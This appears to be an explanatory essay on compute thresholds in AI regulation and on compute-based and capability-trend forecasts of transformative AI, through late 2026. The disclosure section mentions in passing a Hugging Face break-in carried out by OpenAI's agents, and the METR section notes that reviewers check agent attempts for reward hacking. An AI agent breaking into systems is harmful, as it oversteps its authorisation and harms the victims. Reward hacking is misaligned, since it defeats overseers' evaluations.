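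The growth of computing power causes the opposite problem. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will have passed $10^{25}$ FLOP and between 45 and 148 will have passed $10^{26}$ (90% intervals). A fixed threshold therefore covers more models each year, many of them well behind the frontier, while the models just below it also get better. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves to cover models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But a developer's duties would then depend on what its competitors had trained, which they may keep secret.

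Distillation can also keep a model below a compute threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". A student with 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs $1.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. If a teacher with a trillion parameters generates a trillion of those tokens, it uses about $2 \times 10^{24}$ more, at two operations per parameter per token. The EU counts the compute used to generate them, but the total is only $3.8 \times 10^{24}$, unless the teacher's own training counts as well. The student will usually be weaker than the teacher, but it can be much stronger than other models of its size. The first version of the RAISE Act addressed this by covering any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

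SB 53 and the EU AI Act both count compute used for reinforcement learning and other post-training toward their thresholds, so a developer can't stay under them by shifting compute from pretraining to post-training. But a short run of reinforcement learning can improve a model a great deal while adding almost nothing to the total.

Compute used to run the model doesn't count toward the threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes 10 million tokens while working on a problem uses $2 \times 10^{18}$ operations, a fifty-millionth of the $10^{26}$ threshold. It may then solve problems that it would fail if it had to answer at once. Users can decide to use this extra compute long after the model has been classified under the law. A regulator can account for this in its review by letting the model write many tokens before it answers, but only if the model's training compute reached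 the threshold.

Some models trained with little compute are dangerous in one narrow field. Biden's executive order addressed this by setting a separate, lower threshold for biology. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could be risky and think other laws should deal with part of the problem.

### The disclosure of December 2026

Developers keep their training compute secret, so nobody outside the companies could check how well the $10^{26}$ FLOP threshold was working. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of capabilities, had used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining losses the same day. He repeated the disclosure and argued that algorithmic progress had made training compute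 an insufficient guide to what a model can do, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

If that is right, the compute threshold fails as a filter, because a developer can stay at or close to the frontier without ever producing a model that SB 53 covers. Anthropic would have had no duty under that law to publish a report at release for most of its 2026 models. A company that never crossed $10^{26}$ operations would not be a "frontier developer" under SB 53, whatever its revenue.

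McCandlish drew much the same conclusion. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, he argued that a $10^{26}$ threshold alone could miss quite capable models, and that rules should also consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. He reportedly added that the threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. It is unclear how he could know this, since OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in and he also said that Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures.

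Anthropic did not say which models were below the line or give a figure for any of them. The word "most" also leaves room for exceptions, and the exceptions could well be the strongest models. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the compute behind large models, pointed out that the statement is consistent with Claude Mythos and Claude Fable having used more than $10^{26}$. An outside estimate in *my picture of the present in ai* puts Mythos at about $10^{27}$. It assumes three months of training on chips that can together perform $4 \times 10^{20}$ operations a second, at 40% of that speed:

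$$4 \times 10^{20} \times 0.4 \times 7.9 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{27}.$$

If the estimate is about right, the $10^{26}$ line still covers Anthropic's most capable models and misses the ones just behind them, which would be a much smaller failure. But outside estimates have been too high before. Nesov had guessed $3 \times 10^{26}$ for the first training of the Claude Opus 4 series, and after the disclosure he thought that some of those models had probably used less than $10^{26}$. Estimating is difficult partly because chips can do at least twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and laws that count "integer or floating-point operations" count both the same way. The same chips running for the same time can therefore produce very different legal totals.

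His error also suggests a limit to the claim that compute is hard to hide. An inspector inside a data centre could probably have got the number right, but a well-informed outsider working from chip counts and prices was off by a factor of three or more. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish its total, so for now the public has to take the developer's word on whether a model is above the threshold.

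As backslashN noted, the disclosure is also a problem for proposed international agreements, many of which rely on finding and monitoring large computing clusters. One proposal, Plan A, would have companies share their algorithmic advances openly, on the theory that every cluster large enough to exploit them would be supervised. If a frontier model needs less compute than an agreement's designers assumed, a secret project can use a smaller cluster, and monitoring won't delay it for as long. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the really dangerous capabilities require. If Claude Fable 5.0 needed $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and newer methods cut the compute required by a factor of three, a secret project using them would still need $10^{26}$ FLOP to match it, and more to match a later version.

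### The dispute over $10^{25}$

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described the threshold of $10^{26}$ as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended $10^{25}$ for the models of large AI developers. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which he considered reasonable. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do, so more of its models probably fall between the two thresholds. The recommendation is some evidence of good faith, although a company that already publishes long safety reports has less to lose from a rule that requires them.

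In October a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating leaked to the press. It used the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, replied in a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November he argued that the threshold is about 100 times lower than the $10^{27}$ FLOP associated with leading models, and that the rule would favour the large companies it is supposed to restrain because they can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

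The disclosure four days later undercut the first half of this. For most of the 2026 Claude models the gap is less than a factor of ten, and some of those models were at the frontier. His worry about start-ups is harder to dismiss. A run of $10^{25}$ FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the price will fall as chips improve. The forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028 also supports this worry, though one company can own many of them. The forecast will also be too high if outsiders have overestimated compute at other companies as they did at Anthropic.

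Much of this disagreement is about the second condition. SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. With a test like that, a start-up could pass $10^{25}$ FLOP without taking on those duties, so the compute threshold could be quite low without doing much harm. Sacks's "eventually" would still matter, because successful start-ups would outgrow a fixed revenue threshold.

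The debate over the threshold has also drawn attention away from how models above it are inspected, and a low threshold does little for safety if that inspection is weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, credits the draft with good provisions on company security and automated AI research, but considers it much weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, outside evaluators could certify themselves. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and it could never set standards for what counts as safe. The draft would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, though Anthropic later said that it would revise the language on state laws.

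### Revenue, spending and measured capability

A law could regulate companies above a certain revenue instead of using a FLOP threshold. Revenue is easy to audit, and a better algorithm doesn't change whether a company is covered. Duties that attach to a company can also cover the models it uses only internally and the compute it uses to run them. But revenue has little to do with danger. A revenue threshold would include supermarket chains, so the law would still need a way to identify which companies do frontier AI research. The threshold would also exempt a laboratory that has billions from investors but nothing to sell yet.

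A threshold based on spending on AI research and development avoids both of these problems. It would count spending on experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic training data, however the developer divided the money among them. The cost tests in SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act were narrower, counting only the cost of training compute. A broader test would need rules for allocating the cost of shared staff and chips, and companies would have an incentive to book costs elsewhere. Falling prices would also slowly weaken it, as they weaken any fixed sum, because developers could do more work without reaching the threshold.

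Of compute, loss and measured capability, measured capability is the closest to what legislatures care about. The EU AI Act already makes it the legal test and uses compute as a proxy. Kaplan favours capability tests on the finished model over a limit on loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan also wants auditors based inside the companies, because outsiders can't test a model that only its developer can use. A capability trigger would have covered the 2026 Claude models however little compute they took.

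Capability testing comes late, because once a model can be tested, a thief can steal it or the developer's own staff can misuse it. The result also depends on how hard the testers try, and a developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason not to try very hard. A law based on capabilities also has to specify who must run the tests. If every developer must, the burden on start-ups is worse than under a $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold. If only some must, regulators need an easy way to choose them before the results are in, and compute and spending are the obvious candidates. A low compute threshold combined with a spending threshold could determine who has to be tested, and the heavier duties could then depend on the results. Developers with efficient methods could still fall below the compute threshold, so the regulator would need a power like the European Commission's to designate a model below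 it.

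## Compute-based forecasts of transformative AI

Forecasters have used compute to predict when AI will transform the world, which is harder than using it to decide which models deserve attention, as legislatures do. *Transformative AI* usually means AI with an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky focuses on systems that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

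Most compute-based forecasts take the same form. The forecaster estimates how much training compute a transformative system would need, then works out when a developer could afford it. If the largest training runs now use $C_0$, a transformative one would need $C_T$, and effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the wait in years is

$$\frac{\ln(C_T/C_0)}{\ln g}.$$

Forecasters estimate the growth rate $g$ from trends in chip prices, spending and algorithms, which they can measure, and they can correct their estimates. Estimating $C_T$ is harder because nobody has trained a transformative system. It requires a *bridge*, an assumption about which ability corresponds to a given amount of compute or level of loss.

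The forecast date depends on the logarithm of $C_T$, so an error in estimating $C_T$ shifts the date less when compute is growing quickly. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, overestimating $C_T$ by a factor of 1,000 makes the forecast date three years too late. If effective compute only doubles each year, the same error makes it about ten years too late.

The earliest forecasts of this kind used the speed of the human brain to relate computing power to AI capabilities. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s.

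### Biological anchors

The best-known compute-based forecast is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra at Open Philanthropy, which grew out of discussions with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, using six biological quantities as starting points, or anchors.

Three of the anchors assume a neural network somewhat like the brain. Cotra's central estimate was that a brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second. She allowed ten times as many for the model, because human designs are usually less efficient than natural ones. Existing networks suggested that such a model would have about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a brain. A scaling law then gave the number of training examples for a model of that size. Her formula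 was

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

where $F$ is the number of operations per second of experience at human speed, $P$ is the number of parameters, and $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of examples, with $K$ about 1,700 and $\alpha$ about 0.8. $H$ is the *horizon length*, the amount of experience in each example. More precisely, it is how long the model must act before the training process can tell whether a change made it better or worse.

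Cotra illustrated this with a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. Learning a game takes about an hour, so $H$ is 3,600 seconds. She assumed a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with $3 \times 10^9$ parameters and $10^{11}$ operations a second. The total is

$$10^{11} \times 3{,}600 \times 1{,}700 \times (3 \times 10^9)^{0.8} \approx 2 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

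She put the cost at $200 million in 2020, which could explain why nobody had done it.

$H$ is about a second for predicting text, but it could be years for a transformative model. Cotra thought such a model would probably need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and in evolution, each small change to that ability took a whole generation to test. But she saw ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward behaviour that tends to work out well in the long run without waiting for the result, and developers can divide long reasoning into short steps. Skills learned over short periods may also carry over to longer ones.

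She called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. In one simple model, a fraction $q$ of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. No scaling law determines the right value of $q$, and raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the average horizon from 4.4 years to 15 minutes, which lowers the compute required by a factor of about 150,000.

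| Anchor | Starting point | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes (750 million), examples of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
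| Long horizon | Brain-like network, examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

The evolution figure is about $10^{16}$ seconds of evolution multiplied by $10^{25}$ operations per second. Cotra based that rate on $10^{21}$ creatures with nervous systems about as powerful as a nematode worm's.

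Each anchor has a wide distribution around its median. Cotra ruled out all values below $10^{23}$ FLOP, the amount used to train DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of values up to $10^{27}$. She reasoned that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have built a transformative model already. These changes removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to $10^{28}$ FLOP.

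The weights are her judgements. Their running total, counted from the top of the table, passes 50% within the medium-horizon anchor. After allowing for cheaper chips, higher spending and better algorithms, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, according to Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

### What scaling laws contributed

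Cotra used scaling laws to estimate how much data a model of a given size needs, and the smooth trends made it more plausible that a much larger model would keep improving. She couldn't use them to determine how large a transformative model had to be or how long its training examples should last, and her formula doesn't include pretraining loss.

Cotra assumed that training data grows with model size raised to the power of 0.8, based largely on OpenAI's 2020 study. In 2022, DeepMind corrected the scaling laws, finding that data should grow in direct proportion to model size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters needs about nine times as many examples as Cotra's formula gives. The correction made training more efficient, but it pushed her forecast later because she had fixed the size of the model. It would have made the forecast earlier if she had instead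 fixed the loss that the model must reach.

One commenter on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) interpreted DeepMind's result differently. Animals can't easily double their experience, because they would have to live twice as long, so evolution may have made brains larger than they would need to be with more data. A network smaller than the brain but trained on far more text might then match a person, and the brain's size would be a poor guide to the network size needed.

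In that update, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Most of the revision concerned how much computation transformative AI would require. Her main reason was that she now thought a model that automated most AI research could be enough, since it would soon help build models that could do the rest. Such a model might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made short horizons more likely. She also gave more weight to scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain, and found that she had underestimated the computation a dollar could buy in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten.

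### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI objected that Cotra's method had many free variables, gave a range of more than 20 orders of magnitude, and made no testable intermediate predictions. They proposed an alternative, the Direct Approach, which estimates how low a model's loss must be before an expert can't distinguish its work from a person's.

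If the irreducible loss $E$ is the true unpredictability of human text, the reducible part of a model's loss measures the difference between the probabilities $p$ of human text and the model's probabilities $q$. For a text $x$, this difference is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

$$D(p \parallel q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Divided by the number of tokens, it is the average evidence per token, in nats, that the text came from a person and not from the model. Suppose a perfect judge knows both sets of probabilities, starts at even odds and stops on reaching 90% confidence. At that point the odds are 9 to 1, and their logarithm is 2.2. The judge stops at the wrong answer one time in ten, so the average evidence in the right direction is $0.8 \times 2.2 = 1.76$ nats. The average number of tokens the judge must read is therefore

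$$k \approx \frac{1.76\,s}{L - E}$$

where $s$ is 1 for the perfect judge. Human judges miss most of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu gave them a slowdown factor $s$ greater than 1. A judge with a slowdown of 50 learns as much from 50 tokens as a perfect judge would from one.

With the constants DeepMind published in 2022, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.246 nats. A perfect judge would need about 7 tokens to recognise its writing, and a judge 50 times slower would need about 360.

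The researchers then had to decide how long a transformative model should be able to keep this up. They asked Epoch AI staff, whose estimates ranged from about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the length and from 10 to 290 for the slowdown (between the 15th and 85th percentiles). The middle of these ranges is about 20,000 tokens, the length of a long scientific paper, and a slowdown of about 50. The required reducible loss is then

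$$\frac{1.76 \times 50}{20{,}000} = 0.0044\ \text{nats per token},$$

or 1/56 of Chinchilla's. If a developer divides compute in the best way between model size and data, the 2022 formula makes reducible loss fall as $C^{-0.154}$. Reducing it by a factor of 56 takes about $56^{1/0.154}$, or $2 \times 10^{11}$, times Chinchilla's compute. That is roughly $10^{35}$ FLOP, close to the median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor.

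The next table repeats the calculation with other guesses, and with the constants from Epoch AI's 2024 re-fit of the same formula.

| Judge's slowdown | Tokens | Reducible loss needed | FLOP, 2022 constants | FLOP, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 0.0009 | 4 × 10³⁹ | 2 × 10³⁶ |
| 50 | 20,000 | 0.0044 | 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³² |
| 250 | 20,000 | 0.022 | 3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²⁸ |
| 50 | 3,000 | 0.029 | 5 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁷ |

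A judge who is five times harder to fool raises the requirement by a factor of about 36,000 with the 2022 constants. The two sets of constants fit models of Chinchilla's size about equally well, but their central estimates differ by a factor of 400. Their floors also differ by 0.13 nats, which is about 30 times the reducible loss that the model must reach, so nobody could confirm from a measured loss that a model had got that close to the floor.

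The derivation also has a gap. The scaling law gives the evidence in text that a person wrote. When the judge reads the model's writing, the relevant quantity is $D(q \parallel p)$, which can be quite different, and pretraining loss does not measure it.

Barnett and Besiroglu described their result as a soft upper bound and called it highly speculative. Epoch AI later combined the method with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, which gave a median date of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70% chance by 2050 under default settings. Epoch AI warned in its *Direct Approach Interactive Model* that these numbers illustrate the results of extrapolation and are not its authors' overall views.

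### Davidson's gap between 20% and 100%

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's method to estimate how quickly AI would go from doing some of people's work to doing all of it. His central estimate was that automating all cognitive work would take about $10^{36}$ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. He introduced the *effective FLOP gap*, the ratio of the effective compute needed to automate 100% of cognitive tasks to the amount needed to automate 20%, with tasks weighted by economic value.

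Davidson put the gap at about 10,000, so 20% automation would take $10^{32}$ FLOP. He estimated that 1% automation would take 100 times less, or $10^{30}$ FLOP. He based these estimates on seven kinds of evidence, including how AI performance changes with scale in different fields and how animals' abilities differ with brain size.

If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes about seven years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, it takes about three years in Davidson's model, and clearly superhuman AI follows within a year. Two feedback loops shorten the time: investors spend more once they see how much AI can do, and AI does a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms.

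The size of the gap matters for safety because it determines how much warning people would have. Governments and companies could treat widespread automation as a signal to act, but only a tenfold gap would leave them less than two years to respond at the same growth rate, even without the feedback loops.

### Three kinds of bridge

| Bridge | Used in | Assumption | What could test it early |
|---|---|---|---|
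| Matching resources | Moravec's forecasts, biological anchors | A machine trained or run with as much computation as some biological process can match what that process produced | Very little, since it hardly predicts what smaller models can do |
| Imitation | Direct Approach | A model whose work experts can't distinguish from a person's is at least as competent as that person | Measuring how quickly judges recognise models of known loss |
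| Share of tasks | Davidson's model | The share of work that AI can do rises over a fairly predictable range of effective compute | The share of work that current models can do |

Only the Direct Approach uses pretraining loss to link compute to ability, while Cotra and Davidson link the two directly. Davidson's model also combines two ways of making that link, because he used Cotra's method to estimate how much compute full automation would take.

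### Objections to the bridges

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2021 essay "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works" that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. He thought new methods would make estimates based on the brain irrelevant, and that an allowance for gradual improvements in algorithms wouldn't account for those methods.

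Yudkowsky offered a rough biological argument of his own, according to Astral Codex Ten. He argued that the right anchor for training lies somewhere between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and a human childhood, in which a mind learns as much as it can from experience. He expected Cotra's dates to be too late because new methods should move AI towards the childhood end. He also cited "Platt's Law", the observation that forecasters tend to place advanced AI about 30 years from whenever they are writing, as Cotra's median did.

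Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method, but in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defends it as a way to set limits on when transformative AI will arrive. The evolution anchor makes sense as an upper limit. Cotra thought there was a 90% chance that evolution's amount of compute or less would be enough, because human engineers can avoid much of evolution's waste. AlphaStar, for example, was far more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, though its whole training run used less computation than one second of evolution. But an upper limit is of little use to a safety team deciding whether it still has time to prepare, because the team needs to know how soon dangerous AI could arrive. The anchors give only a weak lower limit on that date.

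The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft in 2020. His main criticism, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, was that it combined several incompatible views. Averaging six distributions produces a very wide result and does not show which of the six is right.

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the whole model amounted to the assumption that computing will keep getting cheaper. If it does, even repeating evolution eventually becomes affordable. This is true in the long run, but the anchors still affect the predicted date. If compute grew tenfold a year, it would take 14 years to go from the lifetime anchor's original median to the evolution anchor's.

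The Direct Approach has a different problem, because imitating people is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing their work. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that it isn't necessary, since a program can be excellent at Go while playing in a recognisably inhuman way, and they therefore call their estimate an upper bound. Similarly, post-training gives many chatbots a recognisable style without making them less useful.

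These forecasts rely on imitation being sufficient, an assumption that is easier to defend for a perfect judge than for a human one. An expert with unlimited time would check every proof in a mathematics paper, so a model could pass only by writing correct proofs. But a judge with a slowdown of 50 misses 98% of the evidence, which may include the errors that make the work useless. A convincing paper can also report an experiment that nobody did. Assuming a larger slowdown lowers the estimated compute requirement but also makes passing the test weaker evidence of competence.

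Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks seem to have had similar doubts. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* put their predictions about spending, hardware and algorithms into Epoch AI's model. The inputs from superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75%. For experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. Either the participants doubted the model's link between compute and transformative AI, or they had not thought through what their own forecasts implied.

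Better algorithms complicate all three methods because they reduce $C_T$ every year. Forecasters handle this by treating algorithmic improvements as extra compute. But no single measure of this effective compute fits every ability, which is also a problem for the companies' testing intervals.

### What had gone wrong by the end of 2026

Nobody can yet judge whether the forecast dates are right. By December 2026, no AI had had an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and the median forecasts of 2036, 2040 and 2050 were all still years away. But the growth rates behind the forecasts have been tested.

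Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) is the fullest retrospective. It compares Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with measurements that John Crox took from Epoch AI for a 2025 review of Davidson's model. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their assumptions about spending and chip prices were close, and most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress.

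Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no model can do yet. Alexander argues that she should have assumed faster progress instead, because matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the obvious improvements, and progress is faster on hard tasks.

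| Rate of algorithmic progress | Time to halve the compute needed | Total gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | About 30 months | 5 times |
| Matching AlexNet | 16 months | 23 times |
| Epoch AI's later estimate for language models | About 8 months | 730 times |

Over six years, Cotra's assumption falls short of the later estimate by a factor of about 140. Her caution explains some of the gap, but even the unadjusted AlexNet rate would have been far too slow.

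The forecast date depends heavily on how fast training compute grows. GPT-3 used about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor is $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP. Closing that gap would take 20 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, but 11 years at 10.7-fold growth, which gives a date of 2031. Cotra's date was later than 2040 partly because she expected spending growth to slow. She also used single values for the growth rates instead of ranges, so her model underestimated the chance of an early date. It assigned less than a 10% chance to transformative AI arriving as early as many forecasters now consider most likely.

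Alexander concludes that correcting the trends is nearly enough to fix the method, and cites Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model, which gave a date of about 2030. But Crox also changed the model's assumption about how much compute is needed to automate AI research. He estimated that the best models of 2024 used about $10^{27}$ effective FLOP and could automate roughly 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's model required $10^{30}$ FLOP for even 1% of tasks, so Crox reduced the requirement for full automation from $10^{36}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$. This reduction had about as large an effect as correcting the trends.

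| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Measured growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox's average across several scenarios, some with slower growth, was 2030. The correction to the bridge is much less certain than the correction to the trends, because it depends on the 2.5% figure, which he acknowledged was hard to ground in data. A plausible range for it was 1% to 10%.

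Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 also complicates the trend figures. Sam McCandlish's statement implies that some frontier models used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP. If so, their training compute had grown at most 2.6-fold a year since GPT-3, compared with 3.6-fold in Epoch AI's figures. In that case, algorithms and post-training must have contributed even more than the retrospectives assumed, and Cotra's largest error was even larger.

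Yudkowsky's predictions have a mixed record. Alexander notes that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning and that progress has stayed smooth enough to measure, as Cotra had expected. But Yudkowsky also thought AI would arrive before the 2050s, either because deep learning would succeed sooner than expected or because something else would replace it, and early success for deep learning now looks likely.

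There is less evidence about the bridges. Cotra's short-horizon anchor supposes that training on short examples could be enough for a model to do long tasks. Alexander considers the anchor refuted because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are not yet transformative, but this confuses the length of a training example with the length of the tasks a finished model can do. By February 2026, models that had learned mostly by predicting one token at a time were completing tasks that take people hours. That is some evidence for short horizons, although reinforcement learning on longer tasks also contributed.

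The Direct Approach yields a prediction that people could check now. If the largest training run has used about $10^{27}$ FLOP, in line with the outside estimate for Claude Mythos, and algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2022, then effective compute is about $10^{29}$ FLOP. At that level, the formula implies that a judge with a slowdown of 50 would need between 2,300 and 4,800 tokens to recognise the pretrained model's writing, depending on which constants are right. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it. This would measure the slowdown, but it couldn't determine how many tokens of convincing text make a model transformative.

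On the same assumptions, effective compute measured against 2020 algorithms is about $10^{30}$ FLOP. This is 100 times the lifetime anchor's adjusted median, so the anchor now looks unlikely. The short-horizon median is ten times current effective compute, a gap equal to about one year of growth at the recent rate.

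## Forecasts from capability trends

Forecasters who start from compute have to assume how much of it an ability requires, and their assumptions have differed by many orders of magnitude. Since 2025, the most influential forecasts have mostly been made by measuring what each new model can do, plotting the results against the models' release dates and extending the line. This method doesn't require a biological anchor or a target loss, but it does require a scale on which progress is regular enough to extrapolate, and some idea of which point on the scale matters.

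### METR's time horizon

The best-known scale is the *time horizon*, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It rates a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it, and a model by the length of task it can do with a given reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity do each task as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, or uses an estimate where it has no reliable times.
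2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for reward hacking.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that gives the agent's chance of success $P$ on a task that takes a person time $t$:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

4. The 50% time horizon is $h$, because $P$ is one half when $t = h$.

The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These figures make $\beta$ about 0.81. The same curve implies 99% success only on tasks that take a person half a minute or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

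On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task.

The table gives some of METR's results, mostly from Epoch AI's copy of the data. The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR measured the model in that row on a later version of its task suite.

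| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | November 2019 | 2 seconds | 0 to 8 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 4 to 15 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 2 to 10 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 18 to 84 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.1 to 4.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20 hours |
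| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

### Which line to extend

The doubling time has fallen below seven months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, even though the models were the same. The new mix of tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

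Small differences in doubling time soon produce large differences in the forecast. Claude Opus 4.5 was at five hours in late November 2025. From there, a doubling time of seven months gives about 18 hours by the end of 2026, 109 days gives 64 hours, and 89 days gives 114 hours.

Cotra faced this choice in January 2026, shortly before she wrote about it as a METR employee. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent, faster trend was real, and put her 80th percentile at about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by early March she considered her forecast much too conservative. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a November report by The Information put recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week,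 with the horizon doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is roughly Cotra's 80th percentile, although METR had enlarged its task suite again.

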